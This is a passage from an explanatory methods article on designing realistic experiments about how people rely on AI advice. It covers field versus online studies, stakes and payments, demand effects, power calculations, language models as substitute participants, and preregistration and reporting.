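Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by studying people at work, but they often can't know the right answer there. A producer who shoots in one town never learns how the other would have turned out, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using old loans whose outcomes they knew, but this meant that the customers were not making ordinary investments. The judges' ratings at MIT Solve are a weaker solution, because judges can also be wrong about a start-up.

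Researchers also can't plant errors where they could hurt someone. No ethics board should let them give a false diagnosis to a doctor who is about to treat a patient, so they have to wait for the system to make mistakes on its own. If an assistant errs once in 50 decisions, observing 200 errors takes 10,000 decisions. Fifty participants in the film-production task would provide that many errors in an afternoon.

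An organisation that lets researchers in will have its own requirements. The savings bank insisted that everyone in a group receive identical advice, in case customers compared their advice and felt cheated. Yang and colleagues also decided that they could not ethically hide the bankers' role in the advice. They told customers how accurate the AI was but not how accurate the banker was, because bank customers don't usually ask. The groups therefore heard different things about accuracy as well as about who was advising them, so the effects of the two could not be separated. The researchers could remove the difference in accuracy information only in the online version.

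A single workplace may also be unusual. The bank experiment covers two branches in similar towns, and only customers who agreed to a study of about 17 minutes. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that MIT Solve's AI applied stricter standards than its screeners. An AI has fewer chances to change people's minds when they already agree with it on most cases.

Field experiments do not remove demand effects when people know they are in a study. A customer sitting in a bank branch with a research assistant may feel it is rude to ignore the bank's own adviser, while an anonymous Prolific user has less reason to feel this. Part of the difference between 15.5 and 7.1 points could therefore come from a larger demand effect in the branch. *External validity is more than skin deep* argues that whether results generalise depends more on the meaning people give to a situation than on its surface realism.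 Some customers may have treated investing €100 of the researchers' money as a game, even though they were in a bank.

### Newer systems and delegated work

Even a perfect field study describes only the system its participants used. The screeners at MIT Solve saw fixed recommendations from a version of GPT-4 and couldn't ask it anything, a limit that Lane and colleagues acknowledge. The finding that its written reasons could sway people in 2024 will remain true after everyone has stopped using it, but the 32-point increase may not hold for an assistant that answers objections. The bank's AI was right about 70% of the time, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a banker's involvement could matter less with a more accurate AI.

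Rates go out of date fastest, and they can change in confusing ways. Suppose a successor to the film-production assistant is wrong in only 5% of decisions, and participants trust it so much that they follow 90% of its errors. Overreliance has risen from 60% to 90%, yet participants now follow wrong advice in 4.5% of their decisions instead of 20%. Whether they are better off also depends on how serious the remaining errors are. A claim about a mechanism, such as that people stop checking when errors become rare, is more likely to hold for the new system, although researchers would still have to test it.

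Results about single recommendations may not carry over to delegated work, in which a person gives an AI system a whole job and receives the finished product. If the producer asks the assistant to plan the entire shoot, it makes all 12 decisions, and she approves or rejects the plan. She has made no first choices, so a researcher can't calculate how often good advice corrected her or bad advice misled her. Her errors now consist of approving a plan without noticing its flaws.

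If each of the 12 decisions independently has a 98% chance of being right, about 22% of plans will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.98¹²). Suppose she inspects two decisions at random and recognises any mistake she looks at. If a plan contains only one mistake, she will miss it five times out of six. No one could have predicted this from the 60% figure, because it describes people who had to respond to every recommendation in turn. Mistakes may also be connected, since choosing the wrong town changes the travel costs, the hotel and the number of days available for the crowd scenes. To study how people supervise such work, a researcher needs a task in which they can decide what to inspect and one early mistake can spoil the decisions that depend on it.

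## Designing a more realistic study

Making a study more realistic usually costs money and control, so a researcher should first decide which parts have to be real. Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, offer a guide that starts with the AI itself. They ask whether it works at all, whether someone built it only for the study, and whether people are using it where they normally would. The answers give four types of experiment:

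| Type | The AI in the experiment | A version with films |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Exists only as a label | The film-production task, whose recommendations the researcher wrote |
| Stylized | Works, but someone built it for the study | A simple program that always recommends the cheaper option |
| Quasi-natural | An existing system in a controlled setting | A commercial language model advising online participants |
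| Natural | An existing system where people normally use it | The same model advising film-makers on their own productions |

Further down the table, the AI and its setting become more lifelike, but the researcher has less control over the AI, finds the study harder to run or repeat, and can answer only a narrower question. Alekseev and Strobel don't consider any type the best and suggest combining them, for example by establishing an effect with an existing system and then studying its causes with a purpose-built one.

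However, a study's type is a poor guide to its stakes. Alekseev and Strobel count an experiment on hospital discharge as quasi-natural because the hospital planned to use the system, even though the doctors and medical students judged charts from a database and their decisions affected only their own bonuses. They class Dell'Acqua's experiment with professional recruiters as stylized because researchers had built its algorithms for research. A study can therefore use a commercial AI system and still ask participants to spend imaginary money.

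### The film-production task with a real film

Suppose a researcher has a large grant and wants to know whether the warning label helps people who make films. She can rebuild the task in seven steps, each of which fixes one problem and usually creates another.

She starts by recruiting 60 people who make short films, because online volunteers know little about a shoot beyond what the briefing tells them. The experiments with HR employees suggest that expertise helps only if the task uses it, so the study has to include decisions that film-makers recognise, such as whether a cheap location will be too noisy. Recruiting film-makers makes the sample small and possibly unusual. People who answer an advertisement for a study of AI may like AI more than their colleagues do.

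Each film-maker then receives $3,000 to make a five-minute film within a month and release it under their own name. Anything left over pays for editing, so wasting money leaves less for that. This gives participants a producer's role and their decisions real consequences, but it costs $180,000. Because the money is still the researcher's, participants may also spend it more freely than their own savings. Having their name on the film may matter more to them than the money, since few people want to show their friends a bad film.

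Tasks can involve participants personally without a grant. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use Operator and Manus, two commercial AI agents that can browse websites and carry out multi-step tasks. The researchers chose tasks that were familiar, feasible in 20 minutes and emotionally salient. Participants planned a three-day holiday to a place they chose, made slides they would be willing to present themselves, or worked out how best to spend $2,000 on their own development.

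These are good choices, because people who care about a holiday can tell when a plan doesn't suit them. But participants received $25 for the session and the $2,000 was apparently imaginary, so they lost nothing if a plan was bad. Shome and colleagues deliberately didn't include a group working without an agent, because they were looking for problems in using agents, but a researcher who wants to know whether an assistant improves films would need such a group.

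The next step is to replace the scripted recommendations with a working AI system and record all its output. Its errors would be the kind that users encounter in practice, but they would be rare and differ from one film-maker to the next. To identify them, the researcher could pay two experienced producers to compare each recommendation with the actual prices, permits and dates, without telling them which film-makers saw the label. This works for checkable facts but not for questions such as which actor would have been better.

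The researcher should also state the assistant's accuracy truthfully, so that nobody follows bad advice because of a false claim. She could measure it by testing the assistant on 200 checkable decisions from finished productions. If it is right on 190, she can tell participants that it was right 95% of the time, with a margin of error of about three points. The testing takes time, and the figure may not hold for new films. Giving participants a figure is also slightly unrealistic, since users of commercial assistants seldom get one for their own line of work.

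Film-makers then decide when to consult the assistant. The original task shows advice with every decision, so it can give a badly wrong estimate of how often people follow wrong advice at work. Shome and colleagues required participants to use the agent, and the interviewer stepped in if someone tried to do the task without it. That suits a usability study, but it would keep this researcher from seeing when people choose to consult the assistant.

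Letting people choose when to consult the assistant makes the analysis harder, however. If the label leads them to consult it only about difficult decisions, the labelled group may follow a larger share of wrong advice while making fewer mistakes overall. The researcher should therefore also measure how often film-makers follow wrong advice as a share of all decisions, including those made without help. The researcher also won't know what people would have chosen alone unless she asks for a first choice on a random sample of decisions.

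How the advice reaches people also matters. In the discharge experiment that Alekseev and Strobel describe, the system was more effective when its recommendation was the default and doctors had to explain any override than when its information was only available to them. Results from a study of an assistant that film-makers can ignore may not hold for software that fills in the answer.

The researcher then lets the film-makers carry out their decisions. They book the hotel, hire the van and live with the result. They can also haggle, postpone or phone someone, which the original task doesn't allow. She tells them at the start that she will veto anything dangerous or illegal. She still can't observe what would have happened if they had booked the other hotel.

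Finally, she measures the outcome days later, by the money spent, the shooting days lost and whether the film-maker still uses the assistant. A questionnaire straight after the advice may pick up little more than the wording participants have just read. By the end of the shoot, they have had time to forget that wording, and the costs are real. But bad weather and sick actors also affect these results, and some film-makers will stop answering emails.

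A realistic study yields little data on overreliance because the assistant is rarely wrong. If each film-maker makes 40 decisions and consults the assistant about 20 of them, an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time gives each person one piece of wrong advice on average. With 30 film-makers in each group, the researcher can observe responses to only about 30 errors per group. If people follow wrong advice half the time, and each response is independent, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 13 percentage points. If the label then appeared to reduce overreliance by 15 points, the result would be compatible with anything from an increase in overreliance to a 40-point reduction.

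The expensive version is therefore a poor test of the label, but it is much better at showing when film-makers ask for advice, what they check, which errors the assistant actually makes and what consequences those errors have. A researcher can use these facts to design a cheaper task that resembles the job in the ways that matter.

### Who pays for a bad decision

Real consequences can hurt people, including some who never agreed to take part. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, mentions the study of losses as one reason for using hypothetical stakes. The film grant partly avoids this problem, because a film-maker who wastes it loses the study's money rather than her own. She can still lose a month's work and some of her reputation, so the consent form should mention both.

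The crew should be paid even if a wrong AI recommendation uses up the budget. The researcher could hold their wages in a separate fund, but then the producer wouldn't have to worry about paying them, as a working producer would. There seems to be no way to keep that worry fully real while protecting the crew, which should come first.

The researcher may also notice a wrong recommendation before the film-maker acts on it. Even though she did not plant the error, she still has to decide whether to point it out. A sensible rule is to step in when acting on the error would endanger someone or break the law, and to let minor errors, such as an overpriced hotel, go through. She should write the rule down before the study starts and tell participants about it, even though some may then assume that her silence means the advice is sound.

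### A cheaper version online

A team that can afford only an online study can keep several of these features. The team asks an existing language model about decisions from real productions until it gets four wrong recommendations, which takes about 80 questions if the model errs 5% of the time. It adds eight right ones and shows all participants the same 12 recorded answers, along with a folder of the original price quotes. The team tells participants in the instructions that the assistant was right on eight of the 12 decisions. The errors are the model's own, although the team selected them, and participants can catch them by checking the quotes.

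The software then draws one of each participant's 12 decisions at random and pays $10 if the choice was right and nothing if it was wrong. On the earlier assumptions about the cost of checking, the bonus has to exceed $8.57 to make a minute with the folder worthwhile (12 × $0.20 ÷ 0.28), so $10 is just enough. A partner film-maker could also book one option, drawn at random from everything participants chose, for an actual shoot, but with more than a thousand participants the chance of being picked is too small to motivate anyone.

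Gneezy gives two reasons to take care with the payment. First, in an experiment with IQ test questions, people who received a small payment did worse than people who received none, so paying ten cents may be worse than paying nothing. Second, complicated payment rules confuse people. In one experiment on reporting beliefs, explaining the incentives to participants raised the error rate to over 40%. The film study's payment rule fits in one sentence, which is an advantage over more refined schemes.

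The instructions should describe hotels and vans rather than "Option A" and "Option B". Many experimental economists prefer abstract wording because familiar words bring in associations the researcher cannot control. Gneezy thinks they are too rigid about this. He cites an experiment with the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 20% solved it when the cards showed abstract symbols and colours, compared with about 60% when the rule concerned the drinking age in a bar. Raising the stakes from nothing to more than a month's pay made no significant difference to the success rate.

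People may have done better in the bar version partly because they already knew the rule, so the comparison doesn't prove that they misunderstood the abstract version. But confusion is a particular problem in a reliance study, because a participant who doesn't understand the task has good reason to do whatever the AI recommends.

Gneezy also distinguishes meaningful wording from evocative wording, which stirs strong feelings. Stating that a hotel has six rooms at $90 is meaningful. Mentioning that the crew will sleep in their cars if the booking goes wrong is evocative, and it also hints at how a responsible participant ought to behave. The online version should use only the first line.

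### Keeping the hypothesis out of the answers

To guard against demand effects, the team can borrow from *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*. In this experiment, the 380 participants told a chatbot running on GPT-5.5 about something that had upset them. The chatbot encouraged half of them to cope on their own, and it offered the other half reassurance and invited them to come back. The consent page described a study of emotional experiences with an AI assistant, without mentioning the two response styles or that reliance was one of the outcomes.

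Participants later read about a new setback and, without the AI's help, wrote how they would handle it. Two raters scored the answers without knowing which chatbot each person had used. Dropping the questionnaire items closest to the chatbot's wording shrank the differences between the groups by 27% to 34%, so participants repeating that wording could explain a fair part of those results, though apparently not all.

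Raters who don't know the condition can still reward people for repeating a lesson. One version of the chatbot coached participants to reinterpret the event and pick a feasible next step, and the raters gave marks for both, an overlap that the paper acknowledges. The same could happen with films. If participants explain their choices in writing, the warning label may prompt those who saw it to write that they checked the figures. The main outcomes should therefore be behavioural, namely the final choices and the software's record of who opened the folder. Raters can judge the written explanations as a supplement.

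Behaviour tends to be harder to shift than answers to a questionnaire, so a study needs more people to detect an effect on it. In the emotion-regulation experiment, 37% of the reassured group asked for another AI reply at the end, compared with 28% of the other group. With 190 people in each group, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 570 people per group.

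The experiment also did not ask participants what they thought it was about. Asking is worthwhile, although the answers cannot rule out a demand effect. The film study can do better by giving some participants opposite demand cues, which put bounds on the effect.

### Crossing the stakes with the label

An online study can also test whether the stakes change its own result. The team randomly assigns participants to four groups:

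| | No warning label | Warning label |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined $10 bonus | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Real $10 bonus | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The label's effect with imagined stakes is the difference between groups 1 and 2, and its effect with real stakes is the difference between groups 3 and 4. Subtracting one effect from the other gives the hypothetical bias in the treatment effect. Everyone should read about the same $10, since mentioning a bonus suggests that accuracy matters. The imagined-stakes groups should also receive a flat sum equal to the average bonus, so that they aren't paid less.

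This design needs a lot of people. Let s be the standard deviation of the outcome across participants and n the number in each group. The average of one group has a variance of s²/n, and the variances of independent groups add up. One effect involves two groups and the difference between two effects involves four, so:

standard error of one effect = s × √(2/n)

standard error of the difference between two effects = s × √(4/n) = √2 × the standard error of one effect

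Each group has to be twice as large to offset the factor of √2, and there are twice as many groups, so detecting a difference between two effects takes four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size. The emotion-regulation experiment was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, which required about 346 people in two groups. Detecting a hypothetical bias of that size with the same probability would take about 1,384 people in four groups.

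For the film study, suppose that the standard deviation is again 25 percentage points. With the usual 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detection, the number needed in each group is:

one effect: n = 2 × 3.24² × s² ÷ effect²

difference between two effects: n = 4 × 3.24² × s² ÷ difference²

| What the study should detect | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label effect of 15 points | 59 | 2 | 118 |
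| A bias of 10 points in that effect | 263 | 4 | 1,052 |
| A bias of 5 points in that effect | 1,050 | 4 | 4,200 |

A team that recruits 118 people can find out whether the label works but has almost no chance of learning whether the stakes matter. It would learn very little from finding no significant bias. These totals are also optimistic, because some people are generally more trusting than others, which increases the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 35 points instead of 25, every total roughly doubles.

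Suppose the team recruits 1,052 people for the four main groups and adds four groups of 100, also with real stakes, to test the demand cues. If participants receive a $4 fee and a bonus averaging $7.50, paying all 1,452 of them costs about $16,700, less than a tenth of the cost of the film grants. The cue groups are large enough to detect a 14-point gap between opposite cues, but not a 3-point gap.

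Even then, the team has learned only the effect of offering $10. Researchers can afford to offer more by running the study where their budget goes further. The puzzle experiment in which people could earn more than a month's pay took place in Nairobi. Offers that large raise another ethical question, because people who need the money may not feel free to refuse.

Asking participants to imagine a large sum is cheaper, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Gneezy reports that for the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about risk, large imagined sums predicted behaviour with large real sums better than small real sums did. In another experiment, people choosing between lotteries became more cautious as real prizes grew but barely reacted when imagined prizes grew. Gneezy suspects that stakes usually change the size of an effect but not its direction. If so, a study with imagined stakes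 may be enough to show that the label helps, but not how much. However, the direction did change in the vaccination study that Fitzgerald cites, which is a reason not to rely on this.

### Language models as substitute participants

Researchers who can't afford to recruit 1,452 people might ask a language model to play the participants. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this on an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on the rest or look the answer up. The questions covered five subjects, from college mathematics to law, and the AI's wording expressed high, moderate or low certainty. Wang and Hu gave several language models the same questions and compared their choices with the published reliance rates for people.

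The model Mistral Small came closest, but its rates of reliance were still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, which is worse than assuming that the subject makes no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that this assumption would be off by 4.6 points, and a repeat of the study with 50 new people by about 3.5.

Mistral Small did better on the direction of a large effect. People relied on the AI about 77 percentage points more often when it sounded certain than when it sounded unsure, while the gap for Mistral Small was about 32 points. A researcher using the model would have concluded correctly that confident wording increases reliance, but would have underestimated the increase by more than half. Small changes in procedure also affected the results. Giving another model a variety of personalities to play brought its overall rates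 closer to people's but made its differences between subjects less accurate.

These results don't support replacing people, but they come from a narrow test. Wang and Hu used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, none among the most capable systems available in 2026, and compared them with only one small human study. They also disclose that AI research agents helped substantially with the experiments and the writing, so an independent replication would be useful.

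To check whether a language model correctly predicts the effect of a new warning label, a researcher has to collect data on how people respond to that label, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. Newer models may imitate people better, but their predictions would need the same check. For now, a language model seems more useful for finding confusing instructions before participants see them.

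### Preregistration and open materials

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so that readers can tell a prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards. This matters a lot in reliance research because reliance can be measured in several ways. The participant in the first section had an overreliance of 50% by one published definition and 14% by another. A team that chooses its definition after seeing the data can often find one that makes its label look good.

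In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) says preregistration is negligible in this field. He estimates that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read have openly available data. When he emailed researchers to ask for data and materials, about 20% of his requests got a helpful reply within a day, and most got no reply. The rules he quotes from several large conferences encourage authors to share materials but don't require it. This is one reader's impression rather than a systematic count, though he has read hundreds of these papers.

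The emotion-regulation experiment is an intermediate case. Its plan is dated four days before recruitment opened but stayed in the study's internal records, so the paper calls its analysis "prospectively specified" rather than preregistered. Readers have to take the date on trust, whereas a public registry would have let them check it with hardly any extra work for the researchers.

Open materials are especially important when the AI is a commercial product, because the company may change or withdraw it. The same experiment used a dated version of GPT-5.5 and published the full instructions that the chatbot received. Operator, one of the two agents that Shome and colleagues tested, has since become part of another product. If a team saves every recommendation its participants saw, others can repeat the study after the system is gone. The film-makers' budgets and contracts are more sensitive,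 so the team should agree with the film-makers in advance on what it will publish.

### What a paper should report

- **Participants:** who they were, how the researchers found them, and how many had done the job in question.
- **The AI:** whether it was real or simulated, its exact version and settings, and everything it told participants.
- **Claims about the AI:** the exact words participants read, the accuracy they were led to expect, and the accuracy they actually met.
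- **Errors:** how many recommendations were wrong, whether the errors were natural, selected or invented, and who judged them to be wrong.
- **Stakes:** how much a right decision was worth, the chance that it would count, and who else it affected.
- **Options:** whether participants could check the advice, how long that took, and whether they could ignore the AI or put off the decision.
- **Measures:** the formula with its denominator, and separate results for right and wrong advice.
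- **Demand:** what participants knew about the hypothesis, what they guessed, how they responded to any deliberate cues, and which raters or assistants knew the conditions.
- **Precision:** the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, including for any comparison between two effects.
- **Openness:** where to find the preregistration, data and materials, and every departure from the plan.
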